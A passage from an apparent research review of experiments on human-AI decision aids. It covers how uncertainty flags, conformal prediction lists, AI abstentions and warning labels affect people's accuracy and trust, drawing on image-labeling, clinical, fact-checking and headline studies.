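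Asking people to make their own estimates first may also help them correct a model's odd prices. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they heard that there was a model. When they then saw its prices, those shown the formula corrected the odd ones about as well as everyone else. The researchers think that people who have to price an apartment themselves are more likely to notice its peculiarities. They suggest both a second model that flags outliers and a step in which users commit to an estimate first. No experiment compared the two measures directly, and the third experiment differed from the others in several ways.

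The fourth experiment had no group without a model, so it cannot show whether a flagged price is better than no price.

### When the list of possible answers gets long

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included a group that saw no prediction. The warning was a list of possible labels instead of a message, and the list was longer when the AI was less certain.

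The method, conformal prediction, works as follows. An image classifier gives each of 1,000 labels a probability. The researchers took 25,000 images with known labels that the model had not seen in training. For each one, they went down the labels from the most probable and added up the probabilities until they reached the right label. They then chose a cutoff high enough to cover 95% of these totals. For a new image, the system lists labels in the same order until the running total reaches the cutoff. (The version they used also penalizes unlikely labels, to keep the lists short.) If x is the image, y its true label and C(x) the list, then

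P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 95%,

as long as new images resemble the 25,000.

The list needs only one label to reach the cutoff when the model is confident, but may need dozens when it is uncertain. The researchers made out-of-distribution images by heavily blurring ordinary photographs or covering them with artificial snow or frost. For images that were hard for the model, the typical list had 15 labels when the picture was clean and 63 when it was distorted as if seen through rough glass. The 95% guarantee doesn't apply to out-of-distribution images, but the lists were so long that they still contained the right label for nine in ten of the test images the researchers selected.

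Six hundred people on the recruitment site Prolific labeled 16 images each, 12 of them corrupted, and earned 25 cents per correct label. One group saw no prediction, another saw the model's top label with its probability, a third saw the top ten labels with their probabilities, and the last saw the conformal list without probabilities. The table gives the share of correct labels on the corrupted images that were hard for the model.

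| Display | Images with shorter lists (about 30 labels) | Images with longer lists (about 91 labels) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No prediction | 24% | 52% |
| Top label | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten labels | 36% | 30% |
| Conformal list | 45% | 51% |

The model's top label was almost always wrong on these images, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw no prediction. The label came with its probability, which is itself a kind of warning, but this didn't prevent the harm. The conformal list nearly doubled people's accuracy on the images with shorter lists and left it about the same as without help on the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that withholding predictions might be better for hard images with very long lists.

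The list both warns people and gives them candidate answers, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Someone struggling with a snowy picture may have found the right animal among the 30 labels. List length followed the model's uncertainty rather than how hard people found the images, since people without help did twice as well on the images with the longest lists. With only ten images in each group, that may be due to chance in which images were selected.

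A long list of labels can also act as a false alarm when the model's top label is right. On the corrupted images that were easy for the model, its top label was always right. People who saw only that label got 90% of these images right, while people who saw a list with that label at the top got 80% right. The lists averaged 5 labels for some of these images and 28 for others.

Compared with the single label, the list raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points on hard images and lowered it by 10 on easy ones, so as a rough estimate, it helps overall if more than about a third of images are hard. Half of the corrupted images in the experiment were hard by design. Over all 16 images, people got 66% right with the list, 63% with the single label and 41% with no prediction. If hard cases are rare, an aid would do better to show one label by default and the list only for cases above a threshold,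 provided that people don't react badly to the switch, which nobody tested here.

People may have relied on the lists less when the images were corrupted. With the conformal list, 90% of participants chose only answers on the list for clean images, and 48% did so for corrupted ones. Part of this drop is because each person saw 12 corrupted images and only four clean ones, and so had three times as many chances to choose an answer outside the list.

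### Squirrels and ambiguous cats

An aid can be wrong because the input belongs to none of its categories, or because it mistakes one category for another. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) asked whether people respond differently to flags on these two kinds of error in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. They told 130 Mechanical Turk workers that a model could label pictures of cats and dogs but no other animals. In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to check 15 labeled pictures and correct the wrong ones. A green border meant the model's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower.

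Five labels in every round were wrong, and all five had yellow borders. For half the participants, the model had mislabeled squirrels and other small mammals as cats or dogs. For the other half, it had mislabeled cats as dogs and dogs as cats.

Participants who saw squirrels felt that they understood the model better, rating their understanding 3.18 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.85 in the other group. Their comments show that this was because they could see that the model failed on animals it didn't know, whereas the others had to guess at causes such as lighting or breed. The squirrel group also corrected each error about half a second faster. But contrary to the researchers' prediction, they corrected fewer errors, 4.25 out of 5 per round compared with 4.57.

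One explanation they offer is that people became complacent and stopped looking carefully because the flags made such obvious sense. They also warn that the gap in corrections is small and may be due to chance. The evidence for a difference in understanding is weaker. With a p-value of 0.039 across six comparisons, that difference would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple testing, while the gap in corrections (p = 0.001) would. The groups reported about the same willingness to rely on the model. The safest conclusion is that people do not necessarily check better when they understand the reason for a flag.

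Both groups saw flags, so the experiment doesn't show whether flags help. For evidence that they do, Harris and colleagues cite their team's earlier work, in which people made better decisions in less time with a model that reported low confidence on its errors than with one that reported high confidence on everything.

Even when every error was flagged, people left 9% to 15% of the errors in place. They also seem to have changed some correct labels to wrong ones. Each wrong label at the end of a round cost 25 cents from a $5 bonus, so the average bonus of $3.30 implies about seven wrong labels per person over 75 pictures. Uncorrected errors account for only about three of these. Changes to correct labels would fit the comments of participants who noticed that only yellow labels were wrong but still checked every picture. One wrote that having to check them all "defeats the purpose of the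 algorithm".

### From online volunteers to physicians

These experiments tested flags under nearly ideal conditions. In the apartment study, both flags marked prices that were far too high, and in the cat and dog study, the yellow borders marked every error. By contrast, nearly four in five of the hypothetical aid's flags were false. The results are therefore best treated as an upper limit on how many more errors people will catch when a flag appears.

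Unusual cases were also far more common than they usually are in practice, making up two of the eight test apartments and three-quarters of the images in Zhang and colleagues' study. The tasks were short, with Harris and colleagues' five rounds lasting 90 seconds in total and Zhang and colleagues' participants finishing in about 20 minutes. Nobody had time to get tired of warnings, so evidence on what happens when people do has to come from experiments on false flags.

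Most participants in these experiments were lay people, and experts may react differently. Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, showed mock-ups of an AI aid for pneumonia to four radiologists and four other physicians. On some X-rays that looked like children's, a red box marked the input as unusual for the model, while the AI's prediction stayed on the screen. Four of the eight said the alert led them to disregard the AI. All four non-radiologists wanted such alerts in future, but only one radiologist did. One physician called the alert "more of a nuisance than anything", and another thought the confidence figure was already enough.

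Each physician saw this alert on only two X-rays, and the researchers had picked the images by hand, so the study is better evidence of what physicians say about such alerts than of how they act on them. The split between radiologists and non-radiologists is still plausible. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists gain more from the AI and so have more use for a sign that it is unreliable. Radiologists can also recognize a child's chest X-ray without help.

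Their follow-up tested whether alerts about very high or very low AI confidence, rather than unusual inputs, changed the accuracy of 33 radiologists. Each radiologist rated nine X-rays with alerts and nine without, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion. The alerts made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. The radiologists' first answers were already right on about seven of the eight X-rays with extreme confidence, which left little to improve. The screen also showed the confidence itself, so an alert next to "99%" added almost nothing. The result is weak evidence against flags, but it shows that a flag can't help much when the expert already knows the answer or can see the reason for doubt.

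Radensky and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Suresh and colleagues gave people information about a model's training data. The information made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations when the input image was abnormal, but it didn't make their answers more accurate. Someone who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one. In the cat and dog task, anyone who noticed the squirrel could simply choose "other", but a physician who discards the AI's opinion on an infant's X-ray still has to interpret the image.

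So flags can probably help experts most when they can't see that an input is unusual, such as a scan from a machine that the training data didn't include. The image experiments had no such cases, since people could see the snow, the squirrel or the small chest. DiSorbo and colleagues come closest, because nobody can tell from an apartment's size, or any other single number, whether it lies outside the range of a model's training data.

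Near the end of their interviews, Radensky and colleagues asked six of the physicians whether they still wanted a suggestion when the AI was less reliable than usual. Four did, in at least some situations, and two preferred not to have one.

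## Experiments in which the AI withholds its prediction

People in Zhang and colleagues' study did worse with the model's mistaken label than with no label, so hiding doubtful predictions could help them. But this also hides any doubtful predictions that are correct, and people may infer something from the message that appears instead.

Four experiments give some evidence on how these effects combine, but none used an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. Their systems withheld predictions that were known to be wrong or that concerned ambiguous cases. Ambiguous cases are often hard for people too, whereas an unusual input such as a child's chest X-ray may confuse only the model.

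### Laptops and jackets

Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked 108 people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. The phrases came from shoppers describing one or the other, so each had a correct answer. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", which 63% of an earlier group had marked as unsure.

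A simulated assistant labeled the clear phrases correctly for everyone. On the ambiguous phrases, it gave one group the right label, gave another the wrong label, and abstained for a third. People who saw right labels got 76% of the ambiguous phrases right, people who saw none got 69%, and people who saw wrong labels got 42%. Compared with abstaining, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, while right labels raised it by only 7, a gain that could be due to chance.

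About half of the people who saw suggestions on these phrases said the suggestions hadn't influenced them, including 56% of those who saw wrong suggestions. People can't correct for an influence they don't notice, which is one reason to hide the output.

All three groups rated the assistant about equally competent and trustworthy. Papenmeier and colleagues take this as a sign that abstaining doesn't harm a system's credibility. The evidence is weak, because the group that saw ten wrong labels gave ratings as high as the others, and if ten errors didn't lower the ratings, ten abstentions probably wouldn't either. The assistant also abstained only on phrases that would have made people hesitate too, and users might think less of one that declined to label an easy phrase.

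The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether people decide differently after an abstention than they would on their own.

### Clinicians who saw a gap

Jabbour and colleagues did include unaided decisions. In their study, 259 clinicians worked through nine written cases based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, a condition in which the lungs can no longer keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were, chose treatments and rated the case's difficulty. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the true diagnoses.

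Clinicians did the first three cases alone. In the other six, a model scored each of the three diseases from 0 to 100. The pool of 45 patients gave 135 predictions. The model was mostly right on 107, with an average accuracy of 91%, and mostly wrong on the other 28, with an average accuracy of 10%. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them in place of any of the 28 mostly wrong predictions, but they still saw the other scores for the same patient.

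The table covers the 28 conditions on which the model was mostly wrong.

| Measure | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to the unaided level, but it recovered less than half of the lost accuracy in treatment decisions. Unneeded treatments returned to the unaided level, but missed treatments stayed about a third higher than without AI, a statistically significant difference. Missed diagnoses were also more common after an abstention (46%) than without AI (39%), though that difference could be due to chance.

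Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, or that the case was hard. Jabbour and colleagues add a third explanation for the extra misses, *availability bias*, in which clinicians give more weight to the diseases that still have a score because those come to mind more easily.

The rates of missed treatment are consistent with clinicians reading the gap as a "no". When a patient did have one of these 28 conditions, the visible score was usually wrong, rating the condition "unlikely". Clinicians who saw that score missed 41% of needed treatments, about the same as the 42% missed by those who saw the gap.

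However, if clinicians had simply taken the withheld prediction for a "no", they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did alone, but they gave about as many. Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well they could tell who needed treatment, fell from about 0.75 to 0.43, which suggests that they became worse at judging and not just more reluctant to treat. The estimates are too rough to settle this, since the 41% for unneeded treatments has a confidence interval from 19% to 68%.

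Before they started, everyone in the abstention group also had to correctly answer a question checking that they understood that an abstention meant the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". This makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but someone can know what an abstention means and still feel, six cases later, that an empty space means nothing is wrong.

There is little sign of availability bias, which should have led clinicians to overdiagnose the diseases that still had scores. On the 107 good predictions, the abstention group gave treatments to 16% of patients who didn't need them, compared with 17% in the group that saw every prediction. These averages include patients with no hidden scores, who would dilute any effect.

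The evidence that abstentions made cases seem harder is also weak. On a four-point scale, clinicians rated the difficulty of cases at 1.17 on average without AI, 1.20 when they saw every prediction and 1.27 with abstentions. The differences are small, and the researchers present this analysis as exploratory. Even if cases did seem harder, it isn't clear why that would make clinicians miss treatments rather than be more careful.

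Previous experience with decision support tools seemed to matter more. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one in practice, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher after an abstention than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the other 181. Experienced users may know better what an abstention means, but they were also older and more often physicians, and either could explain the difference.

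### Was it the abstention or the order?

The newcomers to such tools missed 43% of needed treatments both after an abstention and when they saw the wrong predictions. This points to a weakness in the design, because the unaided cases always came first. Any change over the nine cases, such as growing tiredness or hurry, would look like an effect of the AI. A general drift towards undertreatment would raise missed treatments by a similar amount in both groups, which ended up within a point of each other.

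On the well-predicted conditions, missed treatments didn't increase in the later cases, which is some evidence against a drift. But the clinicians had good predictions to rely on for those conditions, which could have masked a drift.

The comparison between showing and hiding wrong predictions is much more reliable because it uses random assignment. So it is fairly well established that hiding wrong predictions prevents unneeded treatments but not missed ones. The claim that an abstention is worse than no AI is more tentative, and testing it properly would require a group that does all nine cases without AI.

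The researchers also picked the 28 predictions by comparing the model's output with the true diagnoses, which no real system could do. This worked well for their purpose, which was to separate clinicians' response from the quality of the mechanism. But a real mechanism would hide some right predictions and leave some wrong ones visible, so the benefit of hiding in this experiment is close to the largest a designer could expect.

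### Animals in the grass

An abstention message seemed to help in a simpler task. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, about 70% of which contain no animal. A model gives each picture a score m(x) between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain one. The system defers to a person when

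θ₁ ≤ m(x) ≤ θ₂,

that is, when the score falls in an uncertain middle range. To choose the two limits, the researchers looked for the range that gave the highest estimated accuracy while sending no more than a set share of pictures to people. They settled on 1%.

In the experiment, 198 people each judged 80 pictures, 20 with each of four kinds of message. The model had deferred on all 80 pictures, but nobody told the participants this. The last two figures in the table are calculated from averages in the paper.

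| Message | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| The AI's prediction, and that it deferred | about 59% |

Participants did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants assumed the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, though the researchers did not measure how long participants took.

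Everyone saw all four kinds of message, so people may have assumed the AI had no doubts about a picture without one and looked at it less carefully. This could also explain part of the 3.5-point gap. At a deferral rate of 1%, the gap matters little in practice, since it amounts to about one more right answer in every 3,000 pictures.

Showing the prediction did harm because wrong predictions lowered people's accuracy more than correct ones raised it. The researchers had balanced the 80 pictures so that the model was right on exactly half. Seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on the pictures the model got right, but on those it got wrong, accuracy fell by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than chance.

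Bondi and colleagues attribute this to people and the model tending to err on the same pictures. An animal on the horizon, for example, is hard for both to see. Without the prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the model got right, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong. A right prediction can therefore help only the third or so of people who would otherwise have been wrong, while a wrong one can mislead the half or so who would otherwise have been right. If one in six of the people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer, accuracy would rise by 5.6 points on the pictures it got right and fall by 8.4 on those it got wrong, which is close to the changes observed.

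Seeing the model's prediction raised people's agreement with it by 11.6 points when they felt unsure and by 4.5 points when they felt sure. This is a problem because people are often unsure about the pictures the model gets wrong.

Shared errors explain how people ended up below chance on some pictures, but they don't fully explain why the prediction did harm overall. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model was right half the time. Any group that does better than chance will become less accurate by moving towards such a model's predictions, even without shared errors.

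Shared errors matter more for whether deferral is worthwhile at all. Handing a case to a person helps only if the person can detect something the model can't, and people were guessing on the pictures the model got wrong.

The message seemed to help here but not in the hospital cases, and Jabbour and colleagues point out that their study used a different kind of abstention. The people looking for animals had one question and either saw a prediction or didn't, while the clinicians saw a gap next to scores for other diseases, which invites comparison. The use of accuracy as the measure may also explain part of the difference. Half of the Serengeti pictures contained an animal, so if the message made people more inclined to answer "no animal", they would miss more animals but report fewer false sightings, and the two effects would roughly cancel out in the accuracy figures.

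### An experiment in which showing the prediction did no harm

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised 2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in their working paper *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Under their best policy, people handle the uncertain cases and see the AI's prediction.

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they had a link to a Google search and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. GPT-4o is a 2024 OpenAI model, used here without internet access. The researchers had calibrated the probabilities, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants earned a bonus for each right answer and were told after each statement whether it was true.

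In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability, x. This let the researchers estimate V(x), the share of statements that people get right when they see x. Simply following the AI would give an accuracy of max(x, 1 − x), because the better guess is whichever answer the AI thinks more likely. The system should therefore decide a case itself when

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x),

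and pass it to a person otherwise. People did worse than the AI when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, because they gave too much weight to their own impressions. In between they did better. When the AI was at 50%, for example, people were right 62% of the time.

The curve also shows whether people should see x on the cases they receive. If it bends upwards (if V is convex), the average of V(x) over many cases is higher than V at the average x, so people do better seeing each case's own probability than seeing only the group's average. The estimated curve did bend upwards, so the best policy was to show x. But the curve was nearly flat over the uncertain range, so the researchers predicted that showing x would help them very little.

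A second experiment with new participants bore this out.

| Policy | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case without it | 68.9% |

The difference between the top two policies could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Agarwal and colleagues therefore found that showing an uncertain prediction did no harm, but not that it clearly helped. Most of the benefit came from letting the AI decide the cases where its predictions were confident.

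The second policy isn't quite an abstention either. People saw the same figure, 57%, on every statement that reached them, the share of true statements among those cases. No message told them that the AI was deferring, so the experiment tests the value of the hidden prediction but not how people interpret an abstention.

### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in how good the hidden predictions were compared with people's own judgment. Let r be the chance that a prediction is right and h the chance that the person would be right without it. A right prediction helps only people who would have been wrong, and corrects some share a of them. A wrong prediction harms only people who would have been right, and misleads some share b of them. Showing the prediction pays when

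r·(1 − h)·a > (1 − r)·h·b.

If people can't tell good predictions from bad, a and b are equal and the condition becomes r > h. So the system should show a prediction that is more likely to be right than the person is.

Roughly, showing the AI's predictions did more harm the further their accuracy fell below people's. In the hospital study, the hidden predictions were right about 10% of the time and clinicians alone were right 66% of the time, so showing the predictions did a lot of harm. The animal predictions were right 50% of the time against people's 58%, and showing them did a little harm. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI was between 50% and 69% accurate on the uncertain statements, and people were right on a little over 60%. These accuracies are close, so this rule predicts a near tie.

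The form of the prediction probably matters too. People who see a calibrated 55% can recognize that the AI is very unsure and treat its prediction accordingly. The Serengeti volunteers saw only a label. The clinicians saw scores, but the researchers had rescaled them so that the cutoff for each disease fell at 50, and they weren't probabilities.

For unusual inputs, a designer may not be able to provide good probabilities. Calibration compares a model's scores with its past results, so it holds only for cases like those. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o on the same collection of statements they used in the experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' study of distorted images, people saw the model's top label with a probability, and the label still made them less accurate. The fact-checking result therefore applies better to ambiguous cases of a familiar kind than to unfamiliar ones.

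The studies also differ in whether people had information that the AI lacked. The fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o could not, and the researchers found that the two sources of information were close to independent. The Serengeti volunteers saw the same images as the model. Amin and colleagues model this kind of overlap and show that people who count shared evidence twice can do better without a weak AI.

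Agarwal and colleagues warn that their method can fail when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. They also cite an earlier study, which two of them co-wrote, in which hiding the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate on some cases. Because a radiologist and a model read the same X-ray, their situation is probably closer to that of the Serengeti volunteers than to that of the fact-checkers.

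Practice may also have played a part. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement, so they could learn how much to trust the AI. Clinicians rarely get such quick feedback, and those in the hospital study got none that could have helped them judge how informative an abstention was.

### How doubtful a prediction should be before the AI hides it

The measured gains and losses indicate how often a prediction must be right to be worth showing. In the hospital study, good predictions raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 86%, and bad ones lowered it from 64%, the level after an abstention, to 56%.

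| Study | Wrong answers that a right prediction corrected (a) | Right answers that a wrong prediction spoiled (b) | How often a prediction must be right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Bondi and colleagues | 15% | 17% | 63% |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | 23% | 39% | 79% |

These are rough estimates from three small sets of cases, but the differences make sense. Clinicians can check a prediction against a patient's history and test results, and right predictions swayed them more readily than wrong ones. People reading an ambiguous phrase about a laptop or a jacket had nothing to check the suggestion against.

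The same rule gives a threshold for abstention. Suppose a radiologist working alone would be right on 85% of the doubtful scans. If the radiologist can't tell good predictions from bad, the aid should hide any prediction with more than a 15% chance of being wrong. If the radiologist can tell them apart as well as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, the threshold rises to about 30%.

Both limits are higher than the 9.7% at which a flag became worthwhile in the hypothetical example. An aid could therefore reasonably use two thresholds, flagging moderately doubtful predictions and withholding only the most doubtful. The aid in the example was wrong on 40% of unusual cases, enough to justify hiding its predictions on them under either limit. But it was wrong on only 21.5% of all the cases it flagged, so hiding every flagged prediction would make the more discerning radiologist less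 accurate.

These limits treat all errors as equally bad. If abstentions lead clinicians to miss more needed treatments, hiding a prediction does extra harm wherever a missed disease is worse than a false alarm, and the limit should be higher there. Jabbour and colleagues suggest training clinicians to keep considering any condition on which the model abstains. The experienced users in their study made few extra misses, which is some reason to think training could work, but none of these experiments tested it.

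## Experiments on how people treat the answers that carry no warning

Warning people about some outputs may also change how they treat the rest. In the hypothetical 10,000 cases, 57% of the errors were in unflagged outputs, so even a small loss of care there could have serious consequences. Experiments with news headlines gave the implied truth effect its name and provide the clearest measurements of its size.

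### Headlines without a tag

In 2017, Pennycook and colleagues showed 24 headlines, formatted as Facebook posts, to 5,271 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk. Twelve were true and 12 were fabricated. A control group saw no warnings. For everyone else, six of the false headlines, chosen at random, carried the line "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had begun using after the 2016 election. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

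| Headlines | Average rating with no tags anywhere | Average rating with tags on half the false headlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False, tagged | (0.220 without the tag) | 0.187 |
| False, untagged | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, untagged | 0.530 | 0.542 |

The regression estimates that a tag lowered belief by 0.032, and that tags on other headlines raised belief in an untagged one by 0.011 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018). Both effects are tiny, and the researchers suspect that many participants never noticed the tag. Belief in untagged headlines rose by about the same amount whether they were true or false, so people did not become clearly worse at telling true from false.

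Tagging still pays if enough false headlines get a tag. If t is the tagged share, average belief in false headlines falls when

0.032·t > 0.011·(1 − t),

which means t above about 26%. In this experiment t was 50%.

A second experiment, in 2019, used a stronger warning and asked about sharing instead of accuracy. The 1,568 participants all had social media accounts and were willing to share political content. Each saw 16 false and 16 true headlines. One group saw no labels, another saw "FALSE" stamped in red across 12 of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps and also "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines. The instructions explained what a missing stamp meant and that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. The table gives the share of headlines that people would consider sharing. The last two rows are averages weighted by the number of headlines of each kind.

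| Headlines | No labels | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| All false | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| All true | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

When the only stamps used were "FALSE", sharing of unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points. This increase, called the implied truth effect, was nearly half as large as the drop in sharing of stamped headlines. At these rates, stamping more than about a third of false headlines reduces their overall sharing. The stamps covered three-quarters of them, and overall sharing of false headlines fell by almost nine points.

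Part of the extra trust was justified. With only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, so a reader who started out giving each headline a 50% chance of being true should have raised that to 80% for the unstamped ones. But the four false unstamped headlines gained trust too. The gap in sharing between true and false unstamped headlines also shrank from 11.1 points to 8.3, which is weak evidence that people became less discerning about them.

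Adding "TRUE" stamps reversed the effect, so that people shared unstamped headlines less than the control group did. The Bayesian model predicts no change, so something besides belief affected sharing. Perhaps unstamped headlines looked worse beside ones marked "TRUE". The participants' own accounts support the idea that they drew conclusions from missing stamps. When only "FALSE" stamps were used, 38% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16% when both stamps were used.

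### Pictures without an "AI-generated" label

Labels on AI-generated pictures raise the same problem, because some of those pictures will go unlabelled. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), ran a preregistered experiment with 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw 12 mock Instagram posts, mostly about politics, and judged whether the pictured event had really happened. Six pictures were authentic photographs and six were AI-generated or altered, including one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

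A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, had a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Both labels lowered belief in the pictures they marked by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wording made no detectable difference.

Belief in unlabeled pictures rose by 0.019 (p = 0.013), about a fifth as much as labels lowered belief in the pictures that carried them. The rise was 0.024 for authentic photographs, where more belief is helpful, and 0.011 for unlabeled AI pictures, where it is harmful. Only the rise for photographs was statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show whether the two rises differ. It confirms that labels affect belief in the unlabeled pictures around them, but leaves open whether they lead people to believe more fakes.

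The figure of 0.019 may be slightly low. Pawelczyk and colleagues had planned to put a label among the first three pictures but instead fully randomized the order. With three labels among 12 pictures, about a quarter of the unlabeled pictures would come before any label could have an effect, yet their formula appears to count those pictures as affected. The participants were young (31 on average) and skilled with the internet, and people who know less about AI pictures might draw different conclusions from a missing label.

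If an AI aid's flags had side effects of the same relative size, the flags would still help in the hypothetical example. If they raised the catch rate on flagged errors by 30 percentage points, a side effect of a fifth to a third of that gain would lower the catch rate on unflagged errors from 30% to between 20% and 24%, far above the 7.4% at which the flags stop helping. This is encouraging, but the ratio may not carry over to AI aids. People scrolling past a headline have little to check it against, while a radiologist can look at the X-ray again, so the absence of a flag could reduce a radiologist's scrutiny by more.

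### An adviser that sometimes gave no advice

In a study of AI advice by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing $5,000. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

For about half the participants, the AI always gave advice. For the rest, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four tasks, picked at random. The instructions told this second group that the AI would advise only when its input was "highly valuable" and that any advice it gave was "high-confidence". On the last two tasks, the AI behaved the same way for everyone, always recommending a good option that the participant had not chosen. The researchers counted how often people switched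 to it.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rated experts (top 30% on a financial skills scale) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The AI never recommended a bad option and it abstained at random, so better advice can't explain the difference. The difference must come from how people experienced the two advisers, including what the instructions told them about each. The contrast between experts and others is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the fall among the others is not significant by itself.

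Abstentions seem to have kept experts willing to accept advice rather than made them more willing. On tasks where their own first answer was wrong, experts whose adviser always answered accepted 57% of its advice at the start and 41% later. Experts whose adviser sometimes abstained accepted 61% before the first abstention and 67% afterwards.

Accepting more advice should also have made the experts more accurate. Their final answers were right 87% of the time, compared with 78% for experts with the constant adviser, but most of that gap existed before they saw any advice on those tasks, when 71% and 65% of their answers were right. The other participants accepted advice less often after abstentions, and their final accuracy was 85%, compared with 90% for those with the constant adviser.

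### Does less effort explain it?

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to *cognitive burden*, the effort of weighing advice against one's own view, which experts avoid when the adviser abstains. At the end, participants rated their mental effort on a five-point scale. Experts averaged 2.14 if their adviser had abstained and 2.64 if it hadn't. The other participants averaged 2.81 in both cases.

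Lower burden is a plausible explanation for experts' greater acceptance, but the data support only a small part of it. The researchers estimate that lower burden accounts for 2.3 of the 15.1 points by which experts' acceptance rose. They report almost no direct effect of abstention once the model includes burden. However, the model assumes that the direct effect is the same for everyone, so a rise among experts and a fall among the others could cancel out. The experiment also measured burden last, and people who had ended up agreeing with the AI may have remembered the work as easier.

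Response times don't clearly support the explanation either. On the middle four tasks, abstentions cut the average time people spent on their final answer from 43 seconds to about 23. The reduction was the same for experts and others, but only experts reported less effort.

Disagreement with the AI is another possible explanation. On tasks where the abstaining adviser gave no advice, the constant adviser recommended the alternative good option, whatever the participant had chosen. It therefore disagreed with its users about three times in the first six tasks, while the other participants saw one disagreement. Experts may well start to ignore an AI that keeps contradicting them, often after they have made a good choice.

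Wolczynski and colleagues tested this and found that experts who encountered more disagreements did not accept less advice later. But the test included only 55 people, and its margin of error is wide enough that two extra disagreements could account for the whole gap between the two groups of experts. Settling the question would take an experiment in which the constant adviser agrees with people as often as the abstaining one does.

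The exclusions are a smaller worry. The researchers recruited 600 people and analyzed 455, after dropping those who failed a bot check, an attention check or a question about the instructions. That left 213 with the constant adviser and 242 with the abstaining one. The paper doesn't report how many people each group lost, but if each had started with 300, the losses would be 87 and 58, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Uneven losses can make groups no longer comparable. The remaining participants were similar across the two groups in self-rated expertise, confidence and early accuracy, and the experts accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention, so the exclusions probably had little effect on the comparison.

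The number of experts matters more, because there were only 115, making 230 decisions on the last two tasks. When the researchers used a looser definition of "expert", the contrast shrank and was no longer significant. A large effect in a small subgroup often shrinks when someone repeats the experiment.

### A chatbot that never, seldom or often abstained

Nahar and colleagues looked for something like the implied truth effect in a chatbot's answers. Their 599 participants read 18 questions on topics such as health, law and psychology, each with a prepared reply from the chatbot. The chatbot abstained on none, two or four of the questions. Half of its other replies were true and half were false. When it abstained, some participants saw only that it was unable to answer, while others also saw a reason, either too little information or conflicting information.

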